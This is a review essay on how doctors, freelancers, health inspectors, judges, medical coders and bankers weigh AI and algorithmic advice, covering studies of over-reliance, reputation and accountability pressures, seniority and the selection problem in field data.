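Language models can give doctors reasons and sources as well as a diagnosis. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and then writes an answer with citations. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The hit rate was 64% and the false alarm rate was 35%, so the doctors were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong.

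The doctors also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 77% | 65% |
| None supports the answer | 34% | 8% |

Doctors were much more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they thought a citation supported it. The citations may not have caused all of this difference. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge the sources separately from the answer, but doctors already persuaded by the answer could still have read the sources more generously. The false alarm rates also come from only 48 decisions. Twenty of the 46 doctors had at least ten years of experience after residency, but these rates combine doctors of all experience levels.

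Trials that compare doctors by seniority tend to find that AI support helps juniors and non-specialists more. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), language model support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. The improvement among expert specialists was not significant. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 28 doctors at four levels of seniority. Blood specialists did better than the others at first, but the differences between levels were no longer significant after all the doctors had seen a model's suggested diagnoses. With seven doctors at each level and five cases per doctor, the study could have missed sizeable differences.

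Experts can gain less from correct advice than novices even if they follow it just as often, because they have fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose two doctors receive correct advice on 100 cases, and each corrects 60% of the mistakes they would otherwise have made. A doctor who would have got 40 cases wrong gains 24 correct answers, while one who would have got 10 wrong gains only 6. To find out whether experts fail to use correct advice more often, researchers would have to report the share of mistakes each group corrected, not just how much its accuracy improved.

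Not every trial finds a clear difference by seniority. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compared 42 intermediate and senior doctors and found no significant difference in how much the two groups benefited (p = .10). According to the paper, the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

Doctors at any level can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants were 26 senior doctors and 24 residents. The scores don't show whether the doctors rejected correct diagnoses or got less useful answers because of how they used the model.

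### The same signal with an AI label

Unlike these experiments, *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested whether doctors treat the same advice differently when it comes from an AI rather than another source. The study included 372 primary care doctors from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. They read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each one, they estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again.

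Some doctors, chosen at random, got the result from an AI tool that used the patient's medical records. The rest got it from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine and that Danish doctors use routinely. Huang and colleagues told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of patients without one. Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 10.9 points after an AI result, 41% less.

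The stated accuracy also determines how far the doctors should have moved. A positive result doubles the odds of an infection, and a negative one divides them by three. For a doctor who starts at 50%, the correct new estimates are 67% and 25%. The statistical model that Huang and colleagues fitted to the doctors' answers implies these averages:

| Result | Correct estimate | Dipstick | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
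| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Doctors used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI, they responded almost as much as they should have to positive results, but far too little to negative ones. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were therefore 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (p = .037).

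The averages combine two groups of doctors. Of those who saw the AI's results, 34.1% barely changed their estimates in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% of those who saw the dipstick's. The other doctors responded as strongly to a positive AI result as to a positive dipstick result, but still underused negative AI results.

The doctors don't seem to have discounted the AI for repeating information they already had, though some discounting on that ground could have been reasonable. The tool drew on patients' records, and the doctors had already seen part of that information in the descriptions. In a second part of the experiment, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and Huang and colleagues told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Doctors who were told this moved their estimates about as far as the others did, although they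 had received less new information.

The experiment is strong evidence that doctors can underuse correct information from an AI even when they know how accurate it is. It is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, because the dipstick was familiar to the doctors, while the AI tool was hypothetical and new to them. Medical schools teach that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, and the doctors had no such rule for the AI. They might have reacted the same way to an unfamiliar laboratory test.

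Seniority didn't seem to matter much in Huang and colleagues' study, where older doctors were about as likely as younger ones to use the AI's results. Doctors who used the results did not prescribe noticeably better or worse in their own practices than those who ignored them. Clinics' use of technology was a better predictor of AI use, since doctors who used the AI tended to work in clinics with more email and video consultations. However, age is only a rough guide to a doctor's standing, and the study did not measure felt power.

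Doctors who ignored the AI tended to say they distrusted it or could not see how it reached its results. None of the doctors mentioned liability. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because malpractice suits are practically absent in Denmark, so doctors in countries such as the United States may have stronger reasons to think about who will take the blame.

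## Experiments on reputation and accountability

People accept less AI advice when someone who will judge them can see how much they rely on it, and their accuracy falls. But people who have to justify a decision, or who may get the blame if it goes wrong, have a reason to accept more AI advice, including bad advice. The evidence for the first effect is better, and no experiment on either seems to have compared people of different rank.

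### When an evaluator can see reliance on AI

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and paid each $10 to categorise 50 blurred images. For each image, workers chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck, and then saw an AI's answer. If the two answers differed, they could keep their own or switch to the AI's. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. He also said that 30% of workers would get a second job at double the pay, and that a human resources (HR) specialist's assessments would help decide who got it.

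A third of the workers, chosen at random, learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. All the workers knew the specialist had been told to favour the people likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with the AI's help, so they had no obvious reason to hide the help they got.

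| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Right at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible switched significantly less often and ended up significantly less accurate. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly better.

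Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible also didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to accept. To check this, Almog took the answers of workers whose reliance was hidden and reversed 14% of their switches at random to match the visible workers' switching rate. In this simulation, their accuracy gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible workers' 20.3. Being watched seems to have made workers reject good and bad recommendations alike.

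That hurt their accuracy because the AI was much better at the task than they were. No worker reached 85% accuracy unaided, and anyone who always followed the AI would have beaten the average worker in either group. Some workers beat the AI by combining its answers with their own, but fewer did so when their reliance was visible (18.5%) than when it was hidden (24.7%).

### Why workers held back

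Almog models the decision as a trade-off between being accurate and looking good. Write p for the worker's confidence in their own answer and κ for the probability that the AI's answer is right. If nobody is watching, a worker who wants to be accurate should switch whenever p is below κ. Now suppose that the evaluator's score S rises with accuracy a but falls with reliance r. One more switch changes the score in proportion to

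(∂S/∂a)(κ − p) + ∂S/∂r

The first part is the benefit of being right more often, and the second is the penalty for relying on the AI. They cancel out when

p = κ − λ, where λ = −(∂S/∂r) / (∂S/∂a)

Here λ is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. If κ is 0.85 and λ is 0.36, the worker switches only when they are less than 49% sure of their own answer. A worker who is 60% sure keeps their own answer, although the AI is more likely to be right.

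The value of 0.36 comes from the second job, in which Almog asked 93 workers whose own reliance had been visible to score 20 profiles of other workers. Each profile showed final accuracy and reliance on the AI. The evaluators earned more if the worker they were later paired with was accurate, and a high score made a pairing more likely. Even so, each extra percentage point of reliance lowered the score by 0.36 points, while each extra point of accuracy raised it by about 1. Three extra switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of the evaluators, 69 of whom penalised it.

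A low switching rate can be a sign of skill, but the evaluators already knew each worker's final accuracy, and the AI would also be available in the second job.

Workers who expected to lose points for relying on the AI were therefore probably right, at least if the HR specialist thought as they did. But relying on it less would have lowered their scores overall. Under the evaluators' weights, switching 4.3 percentage points less often would raise a worker's score by about 1.5 points, while the resulting 2.7-point loss of accuracy would lower it by 2.7. Workers must have expected a harsher penalty or underestimated how much accuracy they were giving up.

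Almog also tested what workers feared their reliance on the AI would reveal about them. After the task, he offered to end their public Upwork feedback with one of three statements: that they worked hard, were skilled, or had confidence in their own judgement. He told workers in the visible groups that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average.

| Statement chosen | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
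|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Is skilled | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Has confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

The share who wanted to show their confidence more than doubled. Almog had reminded the visible groups that heavy reliance might worry future employers. This may explain some of the increase, but the reminder didn't single out confidence. People in the experiments on felt power seemed to ignore advice partly because they were confident, whereas Almog's workers may have ignored it to look confident, whether or not they were.

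The workers may have wanted to avoid looking indecisive. The specialist saw how often they changed their answers, and changing an answer after advice from a colleague might look just as weak. Almog's experiment had no comparison group with a human adviser, so it does not show that the embarrassment was specific to AI. But he cites other evidence that using AI can harm a professional's reputation, including a study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

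### A video call with no money at stake

In an earlier online experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested whether people hold back from using AI advice even when the observer has no influence over their pay. The 220 American participants did the same kind of image task and earned a $5 bonus if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was right. Everyone then had to join a one- to two-minute video call to find out whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

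Participants who expected the comparison switched to the AI's answer on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% for the others. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9%. In both experiments, people whose use of the AI would be seen switched about 4 percentage points less often and were 2.7 points less accurate than those whose use would not be seen. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so the loss in accuracy came from the advice people turned down.

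Participants seem to have known that they were holding back. Of the 110 who expected a review, 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 of the 110 who expected none. Those expecting a review were also more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call (42 people against 27). However, the other group's call included no review of their behaviour, so some of the discomfort may have come from expecting any kind of assessment. The Upwork experiment avoids this problem because every worker expected an assessment.

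The experiments gave different results on who is most affected. In the video call experiment, the drop in switching was 9.6 points larger among non-white participants than among white participants, who showed no response. The Upwork experiment, which was about twice as large, showed no sign that ethnicity mattered. The first result came from an exploratory comparison of small groups, so it may well have been due to chance.

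### Having to justify a figure

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who may judge it, can make advice more attractive. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 people online to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photographs, basic facts and the prices of similar houses. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a small business loan application that a lender would review. Participants then received a second estimate, from either an online valuation algorithm or an estate agent, and could revise their own. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price.

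| Adviser | Told adviser was 90% accurate | Weight on advice, deciding whether to sell | Weight on advice, reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | No | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm | Yes | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent | No | about 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Estate agent | Yes | about 0.67 | 0.79 |

(The approximate figures follow from the paper's averages for both advisers combined.)

When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, having to report to a lender raised the weight they gave the algorithm by 0.19, but hardly changed the weight they gave the human agent. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people see algorithms as objective, which makes an algorithm's figure easier to defend. In a follow-up experiment, participants whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than those whose goal was to be accurate.

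The accuracy figure made people rely more on the agent in both situations, but on the algorithm only when they were deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that accountable people examine an adviser more critically and forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. "90% accurate" would therefore remind them that the algorithm is sometimes wrong.

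The statistical support for that theory is weak. The researchers reported p = .02 for the interaction between the accuracy figure, the adviser and the situation, but they had halved the usual p-value on the grounds that they had predicted the direction. The conventional two-sided value is about .047. For the algorithm alone, the two-sided p-value for a difference in the accuracy figure's effect between the two situations is about .12.

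The pressure was also mild. On a seven-point scale, concern about justifying the advice averaged 3.82 among participants who reported to a lender and 3.44 among those deciding whether to sell. No lender saw their figures, and everyone earned $1 regardless of their answers. The experiment also can't show whether accountability improved judgement, because the advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate and so contained no new information about the house. A low value may have seemed safer to put on a loan application, but that would have raised the weight participants gave both advisers, not just the algorithm.

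These results point in the opposite direction to Almog's, probably because the audiences see different things. Almog's HR specialist saw how often workers depended on the AI, whereas a lender sees only a value and may ask where it came from. "The algorithm calculated it" is a convenient answer. Public officials also use algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, according to Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*.

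### Penalties for overriding

Managers can also punish people for rejecting AI advice. The ResponseSource press release *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin. Decision-makers received an AI's recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants, acting as managers, then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Depending on the condition, managers could see all the recommendations, one or none.

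Managers paid less to decision-makers who overrode the AI's recommendation, even when doing so led to a better outcome. Decision-makers responded by following the AI against their better judgement, which made their decisions worse.

The press release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the penalty, so it is hard to say how much this matters. A laboratory experiment also can't show that many organisations over-rely on AI, though the press release claims the results clearly do. Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override when the decision turned out badly.

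A penalty for bad outcomes alone is enough to distort decisions. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option after an algorithm recommends one of them. The person suffers an extra loss if they take the risky option against the algorithm's recommendation and it turns out badly.

Suppose missing a disease is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. A doctor should then skip the test if the patient's risk is below 10%. If blame for ignoring the AI makes a missed disease twice as bad for the doctor when the AI had recommended the test, the doctor will skip it only if the risk is below 5%. A patient whose risk is 7% will therefore get a test that should be skipped. The doctor faces no matching penalty for ordering a test that the AI advised against, so this kind of blame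 produces automation bias mainly when the AI recommends caution.

The managers in the German experiment and the evaluators in Almog's experiment punished opposite behaviour. One possible reason is that Almog's evaluators saw a worker's average reliance over 50 images and predicted future accuracy, while the managers rewarded decisions already made. An overseer in a real job may face both kinds of judgement. A radiologist who agrees with an AI on nearly every scan could look unnecessary, but one who overrules it and misses a tumour has a mistake on record that following the AI would have prevented. A radiologist who worries about both might reject sound advice in routine cases to show independence, and accept doubtful warnings in dangerous ones.

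### Reputation and rank

Senior people may avoid visibly relying on AI more than juniors do if they have more reputation to protect, but they may feel free to accept its advice openly if they have less need to prove their competence.

Weitzner's (2024) *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* gives a theoretical reason to expect the second. In his model, low-skill workers have worse information than the algorithm and should always follow it, while high-skill workers have better information and should sometimes override it. Overriding can therefore make a worker look skilled, which tempts low-skill workers to do it when they shouldn't. The model predicts that this temptation depends on how uncertain other people are about a worker's skill, which rank indicates only roughly. A surgeon whose ability nobody doubts would gain little from overriding, while a manager whose technical skills are out of date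 might gain a lot.

Almog's Upwork experiment comes closest to testing whether an established reputation makes people comfortable with using AI. He told half of the workers whose reliance was visible that the HR specialist already knew all candidates had a solid track record. These workers switched no more often than the others whose reliance was visible. Their switching rate was 4.6 percentage points below that of workers whose reliance was hidden, compared with 4.0 points below for those who were not given the reassurance. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using the AI less.

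Those comments fit the idea that people with a good reputation have more to protect, but the difference between 4.6 and 4.0 could easily be due to chance (p = .67). The estimate is so imprecise that the reassurance could plausibly have halved the effect of being watched or nearly doubled it. Workers who had completed more jobs or earned more on Upwork reacted to being watched much as the others did.

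So the data support neither reading. They are also a poor test of rank, because every worker was a freelancer who hoped the same specialist would recommend them for more work. Experienced freelancers still need new contracts, and a long record on Upwork doesn't give them authority over other people.

People in high office may also be influenced by being watched. Almog cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that judges use algorithmic recommendations differently when they face more public scrutiny. Most of that scrutiny comes around elections, when judges also have more at stake, so visibility may not be the only cause.

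Rank may matter more because it determines who can punish whom. A junior employee who overrides an AI may lose part of a bonus, but the manager who sets the bonus can override the AI without that risk. Senior staff could then override the AI more often than junior staff, even if they were no more confident or skilled. Some of these extra overrides would be mistakes, and others would correct AI errors that junior staff were afraid to challenge.

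## Records from workplaces where AI gives advice

Records of real decisions by restaurant inspectors, hiring managers and judges suggest that professionals who override an algorithm often get worse results than the algorithm would have produced alone. But about a tenth of the judges in one American city improved on the algorithm, and a group of German bankers changed an AI's advice without measurably lowering its quality. These records are more realistic than experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice. Unlike those experiments, though, most of them don't show what would have happened if the professional had decided differently. Several of the studies cover seniority, but none measures felt power.

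### Medical coders and two kinds of experience

Seniority and practice at a task usually come together, but Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023) separated the two in *Friend or Foe?*, a field study of medical coders. American health insurance pays more for treating sicker patients, so coders read patients' charts and list every condition that affects the payment. The researchers built an AI that highlights sentences where it detects such a condition. Coders who had done more of this task gained more from the AI, while senior coders gained less than junior ones.

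The details come from an early version of the study in Wang's dissertation, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Healthcare Quality and Efficiency* (2020). The company gave the AI to 80 coders in July 2018 and left 468 without it. Wang used 1.2 million charts to compare how the two groups' speed changed. Managers picked the 80, favouring coders who seemed likely to stay, so this was not a randomised experiment. But the 80 did not speed up on other kinds of coding, where the AI gave no help, which suggests that the AI caused the gain in speed.

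| Coders given the AI | Change in minutes per chart | Change in codes found per chart |
|---|---|---|
| 53 juniors (under 10 years) | −2.14 | −0.01 |
| 27 seniors (10 years or more) | +0.12 | +0.06 |

Before they had the AI, these coders took about 14.5 minutes per chart, so the juniors saved roughly a seventh of their time and the seniors saved none. In focus groups and a survey, senior coders said they didn't trust the AI to perform as well as a human, and they complained about its errors more than juniors did. The company had set the AI to catch about 95% of the relevant codes, and at that setting only about 30% of its findings were right. One senior coder said that any highlight, appropriate or not, meant reviewing the whole record.

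Wang also ran a small test of how much distrust hinders coding, with nine coders who had never used the AI. Three worked without it. Three saw its findings but still had to read the whole chart, as a distrustful coder would. The other three only had to check the findings.

| Instructions | Minutes per chart | Codes found per chart |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15.4 | 1.61 |
| AI, but read everything | 21.8 | 1.64 |
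| AI, check its findings only | 8.5 | 1.51 |

Wang's conclusion that coders need to trust the AI to benefit from it is true of speed, but the fastest group also found about 8% fewer codes than the group that read everything. With three coders in each group, the difference could be due to chance, though some loss is to be expected from an AI that misses one code in twenty. If the extra codes were correct, coders who checked only the AI's findings would miss about one code in every eight charts and save less than two hours of work. According to Wang, an average code is worth several thousand dollars in reimbursement.

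The senior coders may have been careful rather than stubborn. In the main study, they found slightly more codes with the AI than without it, although the evidence is weak (p < .10). The study mainly measures speed and doesn't show that seniors rejected correct findings more often than juniors did.

*Friend or Foe?* attributes the seniors' smaller gains to lower trust in the AI rather than to seniority itself, and suggests that their broader responsibilities lowered that trust. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Ritu Agarwal says that senior employees care about the organisation and see the risks of relying on AI. This is quite different from the explanation in the experiments on felt power, since someone who worries about the consequences of an AI's mistakes may check its work closely without feeling powerful.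 However, the dissertation also mentions senior coders' greater confidence in their own judgement, so both explanations could be partly right.

### Restaurant inspectors who kept the last word

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied a pilot in a large American city where health inspectors choose which restaurants to inspect. The inspectors have time for only about 40% of the restaurants on their rounds, so they are supposed to visit the riskiest first.

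In early 2016, each inspector ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then combined these with the restaurants ranked highest by two algorithms and put the list in random order. One algorithm used only the average number of violations at past inspections, while the other used a more complex model and added data from the review site Yelp. The city asked inspectors to work down the combined list, but they could still decide where to go.

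| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The score gives 1 point for a minor violation, 2 for a critical one and 5 for a risk of food-borne illness, such as insufficient refrigeration. An inspector who replaced one of their own choices with an algorithm's would therefore have found about one more serious hazard. Inspectors skipped 148 of the restaurants that only an algorithm had ranked highly. If those were as bad as the 57 they visited, inspecting them instead of 148 of their own choices would have raised the total violation score by more than a quarter.

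That estimate could be too high, because nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. Inspectors might have used their experience to pick out the worst places on the algorithms' lists. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign of this in the rankings, since the restaurants that inspectors visited were not especially high on those lists.

Inspectors said afterwards that the recommendations ignored travel distance, but an unvisited restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one they drove to next. They also weren't noticeably better at reaching overdue or popular restaurants. They did favour older businesses. Their choices had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for the two algorithms' choices. Glaeser and colleagues suspect that inspectors relied on rules of thumb about which places tend to be dirty. In the published version of the study,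 *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) say that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to consider other objectives, but didn't improve outcomes by doing so.

Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the city told inspectors that its data team had added some restaurants to their lists but not that an algorithm had chosen them. Inspectors seem to have preferred their own choices, which looks like egocentric discounting. Nearly all of them did so, and the researchers did not identify a group that was good at overriding the algorithm's choices.

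There are two reasons to give the inspectors a little more credit. The city had asked them to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, so their rankings may have reflected a sensible route as well as risk. Some restaurants may also have had many past violations because their inspectors were strict, not because their kitchens were dirty, in which case the algorithms would have learned to predict strictness.

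Every inspector in the pilot had the same decision authority, so the pilot can't show whether that authority changed how they judged the recommendations. In another city's department, 4 of 7 inspectors with up to three years' service used an algorithm's recommendations, as did 13 of 16 with three to twelve years and 5 of 10 with more than twelve. Newcomers used the recommendations about as little as veterans did, and the groups were very small, so this is only weak evidence that long service makes inspectors less receptive.

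### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

The skipped restaurants are an example of the selection problem. Records usually contain outcomes only for the option the overseer chose, and overseers don't choose at random. The problem is especially severe in bail decisions. As with the suspects Durham police kept in custody, nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have committed pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or committing another crime).

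Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. An algorithm that also released 80 would pick a slightly different group. Suppose 70 of its choices match the judge's, and 9 of those 70 commit misconduct. The judge jailed the other 10, so their behavior on release is unknown. If all 10 would have behaved, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 11%, and if none would have, it would be 24%. The court's records therefore can't show whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

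In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The records can't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. When the researchers filled in these missing outcomes with best-case and worst-case guesses, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

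They got a much more precise answer from the way the court assigns cases. Which judge a defendant sees depends on who is on shift, so judges who work the same shifts see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. Take all the defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. Suppose that judges who release 85% of this group see misconduct from 13% of those they release, and that judges who release 95% see it from 15%. If we extend that line to a release rate of 100%, we get a misconduct rate of 16%, which estimates what would happen if the algorithm released everyone below the cutoff. Angelova and colleagues did this for many cutoffs, so that they could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants:

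loss from discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Matching the release rate matters because a lenient judge would otherwise look worse than a strict one just for releasing more risky people, even if both predicted misconduct equally well.

The average loss was 2.4 percentage points, which raised misconduct by about 15%. Over the study's three and a half years, that comes to roughly 750 more released defendants who missed court or got arrested again. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

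The other 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. (The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to say reliably who belongs to which group, but the overall shares are more secure.)

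The better judges seem to have stood out by using information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about when they would set monetary bail, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic but uninformative events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had allegedly committed a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

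The method assumes that the line continues to a release rate of 100%, and that judges care only about preventing misconduct among the people they release. A judge who also tried to keep parents with their children would look unskilled by this measure. But the second assumption is more reasonable for bail than for most decisions, because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

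### What overseers know that the data omit

The better judges show why researchers can't count every override as a mistake. Overseers may know things that are missing from the data. A manager at one inspection department told Glaeser and colleagues that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits as the season approaches, something software might not take into account. In the data, a visit for that reason would look like any other unexplained override.

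One way around this is to compare the results of people who override often with those of people who rarely do. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied hiring managers who could override job test scores. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall. That is hard to explain if managers mostly overrode scores because they knew something useful about an applicant, since those who overrode most should then have hired at least as well as the others.

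This approach avoids judging each override separately, which would be difficult because a firm never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. But it can mislead if managers who make many exceptions also have weaker applicants to choose from. For example, a manager in a remote town might override the test because the best scorers have turned down the job. The comparison also describes managers who override often, so it may not apply to a manager who overrides once a year and could be right each time.

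Similar questions arise when doctors depart from medical guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and colleagues on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of these departures, and many doctors did no better than chance. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have strong reasons to choose well for themselves and their families, so some of those departures may reflect expertise.

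Judges may also follow or override an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with information, such as protecting their reputations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges who faced a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed while judges followed the algorithm more closely, although more defendants presumably spent time in jail.

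Recommendations can also make judges more lenient. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. Both studies suggest that people with considerable authority still respond to an algorithm when it can protect them from blame.

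### Radiologists and double counting

Almog cites the studies of hiring, bail and radiology as evidence that professionals under-use AI recommendations. That description doesn't fit the judges very well, because the best and worst of them overrode the algorithm equally often. It may not fully fit the radiologists either.

In an experiment, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. Radiologists might fail to benefit because they ignore the AI or because they count the same evidence twice.

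Suppose one in six patients with a certain cough has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 5. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds rise to 3 to 5, a probability of 37.5%. An AI then flags the X-ray because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 37.5%. A radiologist who treats the flag as an independent opinion will multiply the odds by three again, to 9 to 5, and arrive at 64%.

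If the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia whenever the probability is above 50%, the AI's advice changes the diagnosis from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia". Accuracy in such cases falls from 62.5% to 37.5%, even though the AI was right about the shadow.

Double counting on some X-rays can cancel out the AI's benefit on others. It may be common, since the Danish doctors in the experiment by Huang and colleagues moved their estimates about as far when they knew that the AI had already used the dipstick result as when it had not. The mistake is easy to make because a radiologist rarely knows which features of an image led to the AI's prediction. Using contextual information that the AI has not seen, such as a patient's history of smoking, is not double counting, because it would add something that the image does not contain.

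### Bankers and demand planners

Letting people make the final decision does not always make results worse. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks on advice about investing in personal loans. They trained an AI to predict which borrowers would default, then asked 27 experienced bankers to judge ten loans each, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk assessment. The bankers earned €10 for each correct recommendation in a random selection.

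The bankers moved closer to the AI's assessment after seeing it, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's 30% of the time. The bankers were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .23). The only options for each loan were to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The figures imply that the bankers were right in about 45% of the disagreements and the AI in about 55%.

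This study largely avoids the selection problem. The loans came from a lending platform's past records, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted, whatever the bankers recommended. But with only 27 bankers, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2, so the result doesn't show that the bankers' overrides were harmless. The bankers also saw only the seven facts about each loan that the AI had used, so they had little private knowledge to draw on. In a normal meeting they might have known more about a borrower, or been misled by a first impression.

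In a second experiment, the bank's customers followed advice more closely when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, and they earned more as a result. When the researchers described the advice as a banker's and didn't mention the AI, customers followed it about as closely as they followed advice from a banker working with the AI. A human with the final say can therefore be useful even without improving the advice, as long as the advice is worth following.

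The evidence on demand planners, who forecast how much of each product a company will sell, is also more favourable. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system, and ran two laboratory experiments. Planners tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. They also made smaller adjustments as the algorithms improved, so they seem to have noticed when the advice deserved more weight.

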